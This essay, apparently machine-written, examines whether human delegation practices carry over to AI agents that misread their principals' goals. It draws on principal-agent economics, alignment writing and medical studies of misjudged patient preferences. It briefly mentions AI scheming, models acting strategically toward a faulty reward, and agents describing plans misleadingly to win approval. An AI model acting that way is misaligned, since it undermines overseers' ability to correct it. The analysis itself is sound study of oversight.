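# Delegating to agents who misunderstand: what human practice shows, and how much of it applies to AI

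## The argument from human delegation and the terms it uses

Delegation means handing a task to someone else and leaving that person some say in how to do it. Employers delegate to staff and clients to lawyers, and people now delegate to AI systems that write software or book travel. Economists and lawyers have studied delegation for decades, mainly because the people who take on tasks have interests of their own. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have borrowed much of that work and also ask how much harm comes from a helper who is perfectly willing but has the goal wrong.

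Most of the terms can be introduced with a small example. An office manager tells a contractor to "clear out the old storage room by Friday". The contractor finds broken chairs, two dead printers and eleven boxes of old paper, which contain the only copies of the firm's tax records. The contractor assumes it is all rubbish and drives it to the tip on Thursday.

The manager is the *principal*, the person or body that hands over a task and whose goals the agent should serve. The contractor is the *agent*, the person or AI system that carries out the task with some discretion. The failure was a *misunderstanding*, a false belief the agent had about what the principal wanted. The manager wanted the room emptied and the tax records kept safe, but mentioned only the room.

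The story would involve a *conflict of interest* if the contractor had opened the boxes, seen what they were, and dumped them anyway because sorting paper would take another unpaid afternoon. That contractor would know what the principal wants but want something else. The usual remedy is financial. The manager can pay by the hour, or hold back part of the fee until the records turn up safe. In the original story, better pay would not have helped. A contractor paid double would have cleared the room just as thoroughly, and a bonus for finishing early would have sent the records to the tip sooner. Liability for damage might have helped a little, but only indirectly, by giving the contractor a reason to open the boxes and find out what they held.

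Most writing on principals and agents is about agents who understand what the principal wants but do something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this approach to AI, and its case study is "scheming", in which a language model secretly pursues a goal of its own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is closer to the problem of misunderstanding because it starts with incomplete agreements. An ideal agreement would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some cases, find others too costly to write down, and leave out others because no court could verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that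 the reward functions designers use to train some AI systems are incomplete for the same reasons, so errors in them are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

### Trying to help, sharing values, accepting correction

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name *intent alignment*. The definition is modelled on a human assistant who is doing their best but may misread an instruction, fail to realise that an action has a side effect, or not know that the principal would mind it. These mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, because the term describes motives, not knowledge or ability. Buying apples for a principal who prefers oranges is still an aligned act if the assistant believes the principal likes apples.

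By this definition the contractor was aligned with the manager. Christiano's aligned agent also tries to judge when to ask, based on how much the decision matters, how confident it is, and how annoying an interruption would be. It can misjudge this too, as the contractor did by not calling the manager. Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise, since neither "trying" nor "what the person wants" has a settled meaning for a machine.

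*Value alignment* is a stronger property, which requires the AI's own goals to match the right values or the principal's values. A value-aligned contractor would have cared about the firm's records without being asked. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* makes the same distinction but defines intent alignment as the AI behaving as intended, and the contractor doesn't meet that definition. The argument below depends on Christiano's definition, because an AI that always behaved as intended would need no correction.

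*Correctability* is the degree to which the principal can notice, stop and put right an agent's mistakes. Alignment researchers use the related word "corrigibility" for an AI's disposition to accept correction, but correctability also depends on whether the mistake can still be undone. On Thursday morning, when the boxes were in the van, one phone call would have fixed the mistake. On Friday the contractor was just as willing to help, but the records were already under a compactor.

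### The argument and what would count against it

Christiano's comparison with an assistant invites a further step, from the definition of alignment to a claim about safety:

1. People delegate successfully to agents who misread their goals.
2. That success comes from supports that catch and repair errors, more than from accurate understanding.
3. People can have those supports for AI too.

Therefore an intent-aligned AI can be wrong about its principal's values and still do tolerably little harm.

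A *support* is any practice or institution that reduces the harm from an agent's misunderstanding, such as reviewing work before it takes effect or auditing a sample afterwards. The table lists the other terms and the form each might take in the storage room.

| Term | Meaning | In the storage room |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Knowledge that two parties share and each knows the other to share | Both know that firms must keep tax papers for years |
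| Escalation | Passing a decision back to someone with more authority or knowledge | The contractor rings to ask about the boxes |
| Stop-work authority | A worker's recognised right, often also a duty, to halt a job that seems unsafe or wrong | The driver refuses to leave until someone has looked inside |
| Career concerns | An agent's interest in how present conduct affects what future employers and clients will think of its ability | The contractor hopes for work from the firm upstairs |
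| Detection rate | The share of errors present that a review or audit finds | The manager spots six of ten wrongly tagged boxes: 60% |
| Staged authority | Discretion that starts narrow and widens as the agent builds a record | The first job covers broken furniture only |
| Reversible commitment | An action or agreement that someone can undo at a cost small compared with the harm of leaving it in place | The boxes stand in a skip for a week before the tip |

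The claim that people delegate successfully to agents who misread them could fail in two ways. Measurements might show that agents seldom misread their principals, in which case the everyday success of delegation would not be evidence about mistaken agents. Or they might show that agents often misread their principals, with bad results that the principals put up with because they never find out.

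Economics offers limited help here. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that fears of catastrophe from AI agents do not fit the large literature on agency failures. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reply that the vast majority of its models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models cannot show that harmful surprises are rare, because they exclude them by assumption. The office manager did not know that destroying the tax records was an option open to the contractor. Formal models of delegation to an agent with different information are closer to this case, but researchers still have to measure how often agents misread instructions.

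Testing the claim that supports are the main reason delegation works requires comparing results with and without them. If the claim is right, removing review or the chance to ask questions should make results much worse even among agents who know the principal well, and adding them should allow agents who don't know the principal well to succeed. The claim would be weaker if reviewers miss most of the errors in the work they check, or if results depend on how much background the agent shares with the principal and change little with the amount of checking.

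The supports may not apply to AI, because they depend on facts about people. A contractor works slowly enough for the manager to check in at lunchtime, and wants to be hired again. It would count against the claim if evidence showed that AI agents complete irreversible steps before anyone can intervene, that they carry on when a person would have called to ask, or that checking their work properly takes as much work as doing it.

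Even if all three premises are granted, "tolerably" leaves open how serious the errors can be. Everyday experience of delegation mostly shows how it goes on average. Contractors clear most storage rooms without incident, and a firm that loses its tax records usually survives. This is good evidence about ordinary tasks but poor evidence about tasks in which a single error would be ruinous, unless the supports also hold in the worst case. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says that nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough.

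### Organisational theory applied to AI agents

Some researchers have begun to design the supports that the argument calls for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal published in February, sets out a framework for AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people. Much of it comes from the study of human organisations. It borrows span of control, the number of workers one manager can properly oversee, from management research and applies it to the number of AI agents a human expert can watch without tiring and missing things. It also borrows the authority gradient from aviation, where the term describes a gap in rank or experience so steep that juniors keep quiet about errors. An AI agent trained to please may keep quiet for a similar reason.

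The framework sorts tasks along eleven dimensions, and two of them matter most for misunderstanding. *Verifiability* is how difficult it is to check the result and how many resources checking takes. When checking is easy, as with a mathematical proof or code that comes with tests, the principal doesn't need to trust the agent much. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegating party keep splitting a task until someone can check every piece. *Reversibility* is how far someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending it isn't. If a reversible piece of work fails, the system can give it to another agent. If an irreversible and critical piece fails, the system must stop the work or refer the failure to a human.

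The storage room is an awkward case for both. An empty room is easy to verify, and the contractor's work would have passed. Checking against the wording of an instruction does not catch a misreading of it. Somebody has to check against what the manager wanted, which the wording left out. The contractor could also have sincerely said that the job involved nothing irreversible, since nobody needs rubbish back. An agent must already know something about what the principal values to see which losses matter. Blunt rules don't require this knowledge, but they are indiscriminate. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database as irreversible regardless of what was in it, and a rule that no paper leaves the building for a week would have saved the tax records along with a lot of junk.

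They also worry about agents that comply without thinking. In management theory, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that people carry out without deliberation once they have accepted someone's authority. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current AI systems have such a zone too, because a model complies with any request that does not trigger its safety training. The danger grows with the length of the chain. If the contractor tells a driver to "take these to the tip", the driver is even less likely to notice the mistake. A chain of AI agents can pass on a misreading in the same way, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". The proposed remedy is an agent that recognises when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or escalate. But overseers who face a constant stream of such queries start approving out of habit.

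### The objection that human agents already share our values

Critics of the analogy think it leaves out the main reason human delegation works. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user specifies that her distance from the centre of the building should increase. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction still leaves other harmful outcomes possible. "Get my mother out" sounds like a safe request because a human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, and people do not notice plans they would reject at once. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie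 is safe only if it shares all the wisher's criteria of judgment.

On this view, the contractor got one stack of boxes wrong and nearly everything else right. The manager had not forbidden emptying the room by setting fire to it or piling the rubbish in the lobby, but the contractor did neither. The error was small because the two of them agreed on thousands of points that neither mentioned, and the supports only had to deal with the points on which they differed. Every human agent studied so far already had most of that agreement built in. Inferring from their record that the same supports would contain an AI without it assumes what the analogy was meant to prove.

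Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach a related conclusion from contract law. In their example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across a room without obstacles for a reward. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box, under a contract that never mentions vases, would walk around it. Law and custom add implied terms to the worker's contract. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose the job, and will probably feel bad. Both parties know beforehand that law and custom will fill gaps in this way. A designer could not simply load the right norms into the robot, because they depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms from outside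 the particular task.

Their account partly favours the three-premise argument, since courts and reputations support delegation from outside the agent's mind. But a worker has to be able to understand those institutions and care about the penalties they threaten. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is to ensure they carry over safely to unfamiliar situations.

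Defenders of the analogy have a partial answer. Unlike the Outcome Pump, an intent-aligned AI is by definition trying to do what its user wants, so to avoid the explosion it needs only to know that people do not want their mothers blown up. Yudkowsky does not dispute that a machine could know this. According to a note added in May 2024, the essay's point was always about what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

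Two disagreements remain. One is whether developers can produce an AI that really tries to do what its principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI trained on a faulty reward may act strategically in favour of that reward. The designer's misunderstanding then becomes a conflict of interest, which telling the AI about the tax records does not resolve.

The other concerns the mistakes that a sincere AI would still make. Christiano's definition does not limit how large these mistakes can be. Under it, a contractor who honestly believed that the manager wanted the whole building demolished would count as aligned. The only reason nobody plans for such contractors is that people do not make that mistake. An AI might make it, and more is at stake if the AI is much more capable than its principal.

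The charge of circularity is strong against supports that depend on what the agent believes or cares about. Ringing the manager saves the records only if the contractor suspects that the boxes might matter, and that suspicion comes from common ground. The charge is much weaker against leaving the skip in the car park for a week, because this gives the manager time to find the records whatever the contractor believes or cares about.

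## What delegation models say about an agent who means well but misunderstands

Economists built most principal–agent theory around two problems. With hidden effort, the principal can't see how hard the agent works. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal doesn't and can profit by concealing it. The main remedy for both is a contract that ties the agent's pay to results, so that the agent benefits from serving the principal's interests.

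Such a contract does little to reduce honest error, as the storage room example showed. An agent trying to help already picks the action that seems best for the principal. A bonus worth a tenth or half of the result multiplies the apparent value of every action by the same number, so the agent's choice doesn't change.

### One goal, different information

*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes a second, less developed branch of organisational economics, which studies people who share a goal but have limited time and attention for telling each other what they know. The branch's oldest tool is team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop in the 1950s.

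In team theory, each member receives a signal about the state of the world and follows a decision rule that assigns an action to each possible signal. The team has a single payoff, which depends on the state and everyone's actions. The theorist fixes who learns what and finds the decision rules with the highest expected payoff, then gives members more information and repeats the calculation. The difference between the two expected payoffs is the most the team should spend on the extra information.

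Suppose that one old storage room in ten contains papers that matter. Removing worthless boxes is worth 10 to the firm, destroying the tax records costs it 100, and leaving the boxes is worth 0. If the contractor can't reach the manager, removing the boxes yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the best rule is to leave them alone. If the contractor can ring a manager who knows what the boxes hold, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a phone call is worth making if it costs less than 9. Marschak and Radner used the same method to analyse management by exception, in which people work alone and confer only when one of them sees something abnormal.

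Team theory fits a well-meaning agent better than the theory of incentives does, but it assumes that team members know how uncertain they are. The contractor in this calculation knows that one room in ten is dangerous, while the contractor in the original story assumed the boxes were rubbish and saw no reason to ring.

In team theory, where everyone shares the same payoff, giving a member more accurate information cannot lower the team's expected payoff, because that member could always keep using the old decision rule. Garicano and Prat point out that this is not generally true when people have different goals.

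### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Suppose the firm wants the empty storage room refitted and asks the contractor to find a design. The possible designs all look alike until someone investigates them. In the simplest version of the model, only two are worth considering. One brings the firm a gain of B, and the other brings it nothing. One of the two, possibly the same one, brings the contractor a private benefit of V, perhaps because it will look good in a portfolio, and the other brings the contractor none.

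The congruence parameter, α, is the chance that the same design is best for both the principal and the agent. More generally, α is the share of B that the principal can expect when the agent chooses, and β is the share of V that the agent can expect when the principal chooses.

Both sides can investigate. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. Their expected payoffs, before each subtracts the cost of investigating, are:

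| | Principal keeps formal authority | Principal delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B | e·α·B + (1−e)·E·B |
| Agent's payoff | E·β·V + (1−E)·e·V | e·V + (1−e)·E·β·V |

A principal who keeps formal authority and knows the options picks the best design for the firm. If the principal has learned nothing, they approve whatever the agent proposes, so the agent has real authority without formal authority. Under delegation, an informed agent picks their own favourite design, and nobody can overrule the choice. If only the principal is informed, the agent takes the principal's suggestion.

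Suppose the principal's preferred option is worth B = 100 to her, she learns the options with probability E = 0.3, the agent learns them with probability e = 0.8, and the two prefer the same option with probability α = 0.9. Keeping authority is then worth 30 + 50.4 = 80.4 to her, and delegating is worth 72 + 6 = 78. The difference of 2.4 equals E·e·(1−α)·B, because the right to overrule matters only when both know the options and disagree. If these probabilities were fixed, she would never gain by giving up that right. But delegating changes them, because an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate and the principal has less. If e rises to 0.9 and E drops to 0.2, delegating is worth 83, more than the 80.4 from keeping authority.

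Aghion and Tirole's model does not include misunderstanding. An informed agent knows which design the firm would prefer and may still propose the other one. But α can also stand for the chance that the agent has understood the principal, though Aghion and Tirole do not use it this way. The contractor then wants only what the firm wants but may be wrong about what the room is for, and α is the chance that the firm does want the design the contractor thinks it wants. The formulas for the principal's payoff stay the same.

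Some of the model applies well to agents who misunderstand. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal could raise congruence through recruitment and training, which can also improve understanding. They also note that if E is greater than α, a principal who has delegated is better off when the agent learns nothing. In the adapted version, hard work by an agent who probably has the goal wrong makes things worse. For example, the contractor would still have had the tax records on Friday if they had worked less hard.

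One problem with the adaptation is that, in the original model, delegation encourages initiative because agents dislike being overruled. The agent's return on extra investigation is (1−E)·V if the principal keeps authority and (1−β·E)·V if the principal delegates. An agent who shares the principal's goal is just as happy when the principal chooses, so β is 1 and the two expressions are equal. Such an agent may still investigate less if the principal seems likely to find the answer anyway, but the principal no longer has this direct reason to give up the right to overrule.

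The more serious problem is that a misread design can do damage. In the simple version, the worse of the two designs brings the firm nothing but does no damage, so an uninformed principal can safely approve any proposal. If a misread design costs the firm L, blind approval is worth α·B − (1−α)·L, which is positive only when α is greater than L/(B+L). With B at 100 and L at 900, the agent must have understood correctly more than 90% of the time. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant with one harmful option, in which the principal withholds approval until the agent produces evidence that rules it out. That requires the agent to know which option is harmful, which the contractor did not.

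The distinction between formal and real authority still applies when the agent means well but misunderstands. The right to overrule is worth E·e·(1−α)·B, so a principal who never learns anything about the options gains nothing from it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. For example, company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. An AI system may accept every correction its principal offers and still have full real authority if the principal has no time to look at its plans.

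Evidence from firms is consistent with part of the theory. Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, list how closely preferences align among the factors that help explain how much firms delegate. This doesn't settle how much understanding matters, because a head office that delegates to a division manager might trust the manager's motives, the manager's grasp of what it wants, or both.

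### A steady bias and a random misreading

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for advice. In the standard example, which *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) also uses, the best decision for the principal is a point ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the actual decision is p, the principal loses (p−ω)². The agent knows ω but prefers ω + b, where b is a fixed bias known to both. For example, a department head might always want a slightly bigger budget than the firm should grant.

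If the principal delegates, the agent picks ω + b, and the principal loses b² every time. If the principal decides without any information, the best choice is the midpoint, 0.5, and the average loss is the variance of ω, which is 1/12. Delegation is better when b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29.

The principal could instead ask the agent for advice, but the agent's bias makes the advice less informative. If the principal took the agent's word for ω, the agent would overstate it by b. The principal knows this and discounts the report, so the agent overstates it further. With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly report at most whether ω is below or above 0.3. The principal responds with 0.15 or 0.65 and loses about 0.031 on average, roughly three times the 0.01 lost by delegating. Dessein shows more generally that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest isn't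 too large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

Suppose the agent has no bias but misreads the principal. The agent believes the best decision is ω + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The principal's average loss from delegating is then σ², so delegating is better than deciding uninformed when σ is below about 0.29. This is the same threshold as for bias, but the advice is different.

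An agent without a bias has no reason to exaggerate, so asking for advice works again, and it can be better than delegating. With σ = 0.2, the loss from delegating is 0.04. A principal who knows how unreliable the agent's reading is can lower the loss to about 0.027 by giving the reading about two-thirds of the weight and the midpoint the rest. The agent could do the same weighting, but only if they knew how often they misread people. A sincere agent who always overshoots by 0.1 is even easier to deal with, because the principal can subtract 0.1 and the agent won't inflate the next figure to compensate.

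Agents with the same average loss can also differ in when the losses occur. An agent with a bias of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01 every time. An agent who understands the principal perfectly 99 times in 100, but misses by the full length of the line the other time, also causes an average loss of 0.01. The principal can plan for the first agent's steady losses, while the second agent builds up an excellent record before making one large error.

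### Why a veto can hurt, and when it can't

Dessein found that in this kind of model, keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In the uniform example, as Mylovanov restates the result, full delegation beats a veto whenever the bias b is no more than (1−p₀)/3, where p₀ is the default decision that follows a veto. If the default is 0.5, full delegation is better for any bias up to about 0.17.

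The harm comes from the agent's response. Suppose b is 0.1, the default is 0.5, and the agent has always proposed ω + 0.1. When ω is 0.55, the agent proposes 0.65. The principal works out ω, sees that 0.5 is closer to it than 0.65, and vetoes the proposal. The next time ω is 0.55, the agent proposes 0.75. The principal infers that ω is 0.65 and approves. The decision is 0.1 higher than the agent wants, but the agent prefers it to the default, which is 0.15 too low. The principal can then no longer reliably infer ω from proposals near the default, and ends up approving some exaggerated plans and rejecting some reasonable ones.

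Even with a biased agent, this result depends on the details of the model. Mylovanov shows that a principal who can choose the default can keep a veto without doing worse than under full delegation. With b = 0.1 and a default of 0.9, the principal approves every proposal up to 0.9, because the default would be worse, and the agent has no reason to propose anything higher. The average loss falls to about 0.0087, slightly less than under full delegation. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino 2007) describes a model in which a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of disagreement, provided it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals.

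An agent without bias wants the same thing as the principal, so it has no reason to distort its proposals, and the team-theory result applies. A veto gives the principal an extra option, which the principal can leave unused whenever it wouldn't help. The veto may still slow decisions, and a careless principal may veto good plans.

A veto is also more useful against misunderstanding than against bias. In Dessein's model, the biased agent knows everything that matters, so the principal has no information to add. When an agent has misunderstood what the principal wants, the principal has the missing information. A manager who saw "eleven boxes of old paper: tip" on a disposal list could have vetoed that entry and saved the tax records.

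The argument assumes the agent accepts that the principal might know better. Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, models principals and agents who openly disagree about which decisions will succeed, even though neither has private information. An agent who is certain of a wrong reading could think a veto would hurt the principal, and might describe the plan misleadingly to get it approved. Good intentions therefore don't guarantee that a veto is harmless, because the agent also has to be willing to take correction.

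### Delegating when values and ability are both uncertain

Aghion and Tirole's model and Dessein's both assume that the principal knows how far the agent's preferences differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unrealistic for AI systems and treats the agent's values and ability as uncertain. Its framework has three parts: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the range of options and problems open to it).

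They find that willingness to hand over any decision, which they call universal delegation, is extremely demanding. If principal and agent have the same values, it requires "total trust", which means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect the same. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Whenever the principal would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too.

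Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and is about to be offered a bet on it at an unknown price. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the agent is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if the agent says 60% and certainly won't if the agent says 40%. At every price, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the agent choose as by choosing alone, although the two would still disagree about some bets. If a bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, an agent who estimates 60% will decline it, but the principal, on hearing that estimate, would want to take it.

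Another example comes close to modelling a random misreading. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always does. Bob can first look into another box, which tells him one value that Alice's box doesn't contain. But his payoff from opening Alice's box differs from hers by a fixed amount, either 4 more or 3 less, with equal chance. If Bob instead wanted only what was good for Alice, but misjudged what opening was worth to her by the same amounts, he would make the same choices.

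Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice gets about 1.92 if Bob decides and 2 if she decides for herself, so she should decide for herself. If Bob had the same information and knew her payoffs correctly, she would get 2.33 by delegating. A question that cleared up the misunderstanding would therefore be worth about 0.33 to her, because she could then delegate instead of deciding for herself.

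An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, can matter more than its accuracy or values. In a third example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice faces one of three boxes while Bob faces one of five, including two that always pay out. If each box is equally likely, Alice averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through Bob, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged a small fee. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can also do great harm if the extra options are bad.

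Their framework assumes that principal and agent both maximise expected utility, which they concede rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks. They suggest that principals could learn whom to trust by trial and error, though less so as the stakes rise. In the formal results, the principal also hands over each decision with no review before the agent acts and no way to undo the outcome. The finding that universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment is therefore strong evidence against handing everything over permanently, but much weaker evidence against delegating to an agent whose principal can still step in.

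### Adding up the supports

None of these models puts asking, reviewing and undoing into one calculation. A simple formula can:

Expected loss = m(1−a)(1−d)(1−r)L

Here m is the chance that the agent misreads the task, and L is the harm a misreading does if nothing stops it. An agent who has misread the task asks before acting with probability a. If the agent doesn't ask, d is the chance that a review catches the error in time. If the review misses it, r is the share of the harm that the principal can still undo.

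Suppose the agent misreads one task in five and each misreading does 100 units of harm. The table adds one support at a time.

| What is in place | Value | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| No supports | m = 0.2, L = 100 | 20 |
| The agent asks first in half of the misread tasks | a = 0.5 | 10 |
| Review catches half of the errors that remain | d = 0.5 | 5 |
| The principal can recover 80% of the remaining harm | r = 0.8 | 1 |

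None of these supports is especially good. The agent stays silent half the time and the reviewer misses half the errors, but the supports together, including the chance to undo most of the damage, cut the expected loss by 95%. Without them, the agent would have to misread only one task in a hundred to get the same result. Supports can therefore stand in for accurate understanding, but these figures are illustrative, and how well the supports do so in practice depends on the real values of a, d and r.

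Multiplying the figures assumes that the supports work independently. A reviewer must be as likely to catch the misreadings the agent didn't ask about as the ones the agent did, and the harm that gets past the reviewer must be as easy to undo as any other. If everyone tends to miss the same subtle errors, the true loss is higher. For the same reason, *a* must be the chance that the agent asks about the particular misreading, not the rate at which the agent asks questions in general. An agent who rings the manager about every broken chair but never about the boxes has an *a* of zero when the misreading is about the boxes.

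The formula also assumes that a question always clears up the misunderstanding and that a review always leads to the right correction. It counts only what review catches and leaves out deterrence. Aghion and Tirole point out that in standard monitoring models both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, so closer checking makes the agent behave better. Closer checking can't deter agents from doing something they don't know is wrong.

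In the example, supports save 19 units per task, so they are worth having only if the questions, reviews and precautions cost less than that on average, including those spent on tasks the agent understood. If L were 5 instead of 100, supports would save less than 1 unit per task, and the manager might sensibly let the contractor work without them.

When the harm is permanent, r is zero, and with the same amount of asking and reviewing, one task in twenty still ends in the full loss. If that loss would close the firm, the firm would probably not survive its first few dozen tasks.

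## How often professionals misjudge what their clients want

The misreading rate in that calculation, one task in five, was invented. Researchers have measured real rates, mostly in medicine, where a doctor can treat the disease correctly and still give the patient a treatment they would have turned down.

The best-known numbers appear in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, an article by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) in the medical journal BMJ. Doctors believe keeping the breast is a top priority for 71% of patients with breast cancer, but only 7% of patients say it is. They believe living as long as possible is a top priority for 96% of patients considering chemotherapy, while 59% of those patients say it is.

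### Where the 71% comes from

Both pairs of figures go back to *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), a small study designed to develop a questionnaire. Its three surveys covered surgery, breast reconstruction, and chemotherapy or hormone therapy. On average, 17 patients and 21 providers answered each one.

An earlier conference abstract, *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008), apparently describes the same surveys. Breast cancer survivors and providers rated a list of facts and goals from 1 to 4 by their importance to patients' decisions, then picked the three most important. Fourteen providers and 15 patients answered the questions on surgery. The widely quoted percentages match those counts, since 71% is ten of 14 providers and 7% is one of 15 patients. The chemotherapy figures also match,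 as 26 of 27 providers and ten of 17 patients.

"A top priority" most likely meant one ranked among the top three, and the patients were survivors looking back on a decision they had already made. A result of one patient in 15 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%.

A larger survey suggests that the original study's 7% was too low. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (*Measuring decision quality*, 2012) heard from 440 women treated at four American cancer centres, on average two and a half years after diagnosis. At least 30% put keeping the breast among their top three concerns. If the providers' 71% is about right, the gap is at most about 40 percentage points, not 64. Providers still seem to overestimate how much this matters to patients, but the original study was too small to show by how much.

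Sepucha and colleagues also used the larger survey to check whether women got the operation that suited them. They built a statistical model that used a woman's goals and the stage of her cancer to predict whether she would have the whole breast removed or only the tumour. The prediction matched the actual operation for 89% of women. This figure somewhat overstates how well the doctors did, because about seven in ten of these women had only the tumour removed, so predicting that for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Some women may also have adjusted their goals to fit the operation they had. Even so, the result suggests that doctors can be wrong about what patients in general care about while most patients still get a suitable operation. This is probably because patients have a say before surgery.

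### Why these errors stay silent

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn use the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's inference about what a fully informed patient would choose. A *preference misdiagnosis* is a wrong inference about this. It is a misunderstanding in the sense used so far, except that the inference is judged against what the patient would want after learning the facts, which may differ from what the patient asks for.

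They illustrate it with two women. Linda, who is 58, has breast surgery, and the pathologist then finds no cancer in the tissue. Someone had mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Her mastectomy goes well, but she later talks to a friend her age who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer did any harm. Susan realises she would have chosen the same but says nothing, so her hospital never learns that she too had surgery she didn't need.

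The error in Linda's case left evidence on a microscope slide, but finding the one in Susan's required knowing what she would have chosen with better information. Susan herself found out only by chance, and her surgeon never did. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (2012), the longer King's Fund report behind the article, adds that doctors rarely face any consequence for misjudging what a patient wants.

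Asking patients afterwards whether they are satisfied may not reveal much about whether their treatment matched their goals. In the survey of 440 women, those whose operation didn't match their goals were about as confident in the decision as the others (9.07 against 9.12 out of 10). They were also nearly as likely to say they would choose the same surgery again (85% against 91%, a difference that could be due to chance). The model may have mislabelled some of them, or people may come to accept an operation they can't reverse, and a hospital couldn't tell which from satisfaction scores alone.

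### Relatives who decide for patients

When patients can no longer decide for themselves, a surrogate, usually a close relative, often decides for them. In many places the surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, so researchers can test how well surrogates predict that choice.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, reviewed research on how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. The review found 16 studies, covering 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*. For example, a patient might imagine a stroke that left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and say which treatments they would want. The surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. More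 than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

Surrogates were right about what patients wanted 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't significantly improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of dementia studies, reports a similar median of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%.

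Even these percentages overstate how well surrogates know what patients want, because patients often want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a later study with the same main title as the 2006 review, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a sudden stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. They did no better than chance at predicting whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, a question on which patients were more evenly split.

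Surrogates also seem to be poor judges of their own accuracy. In a study of African-American dialysis patients described in the life-story paper, only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care, and agreement had little to do with how confident the surrogate felt. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which talking about end-of-life wishes mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. A surrogate who feels sure has little reason to look for more evidence, such as a letter or a friend's memory of a conversation.

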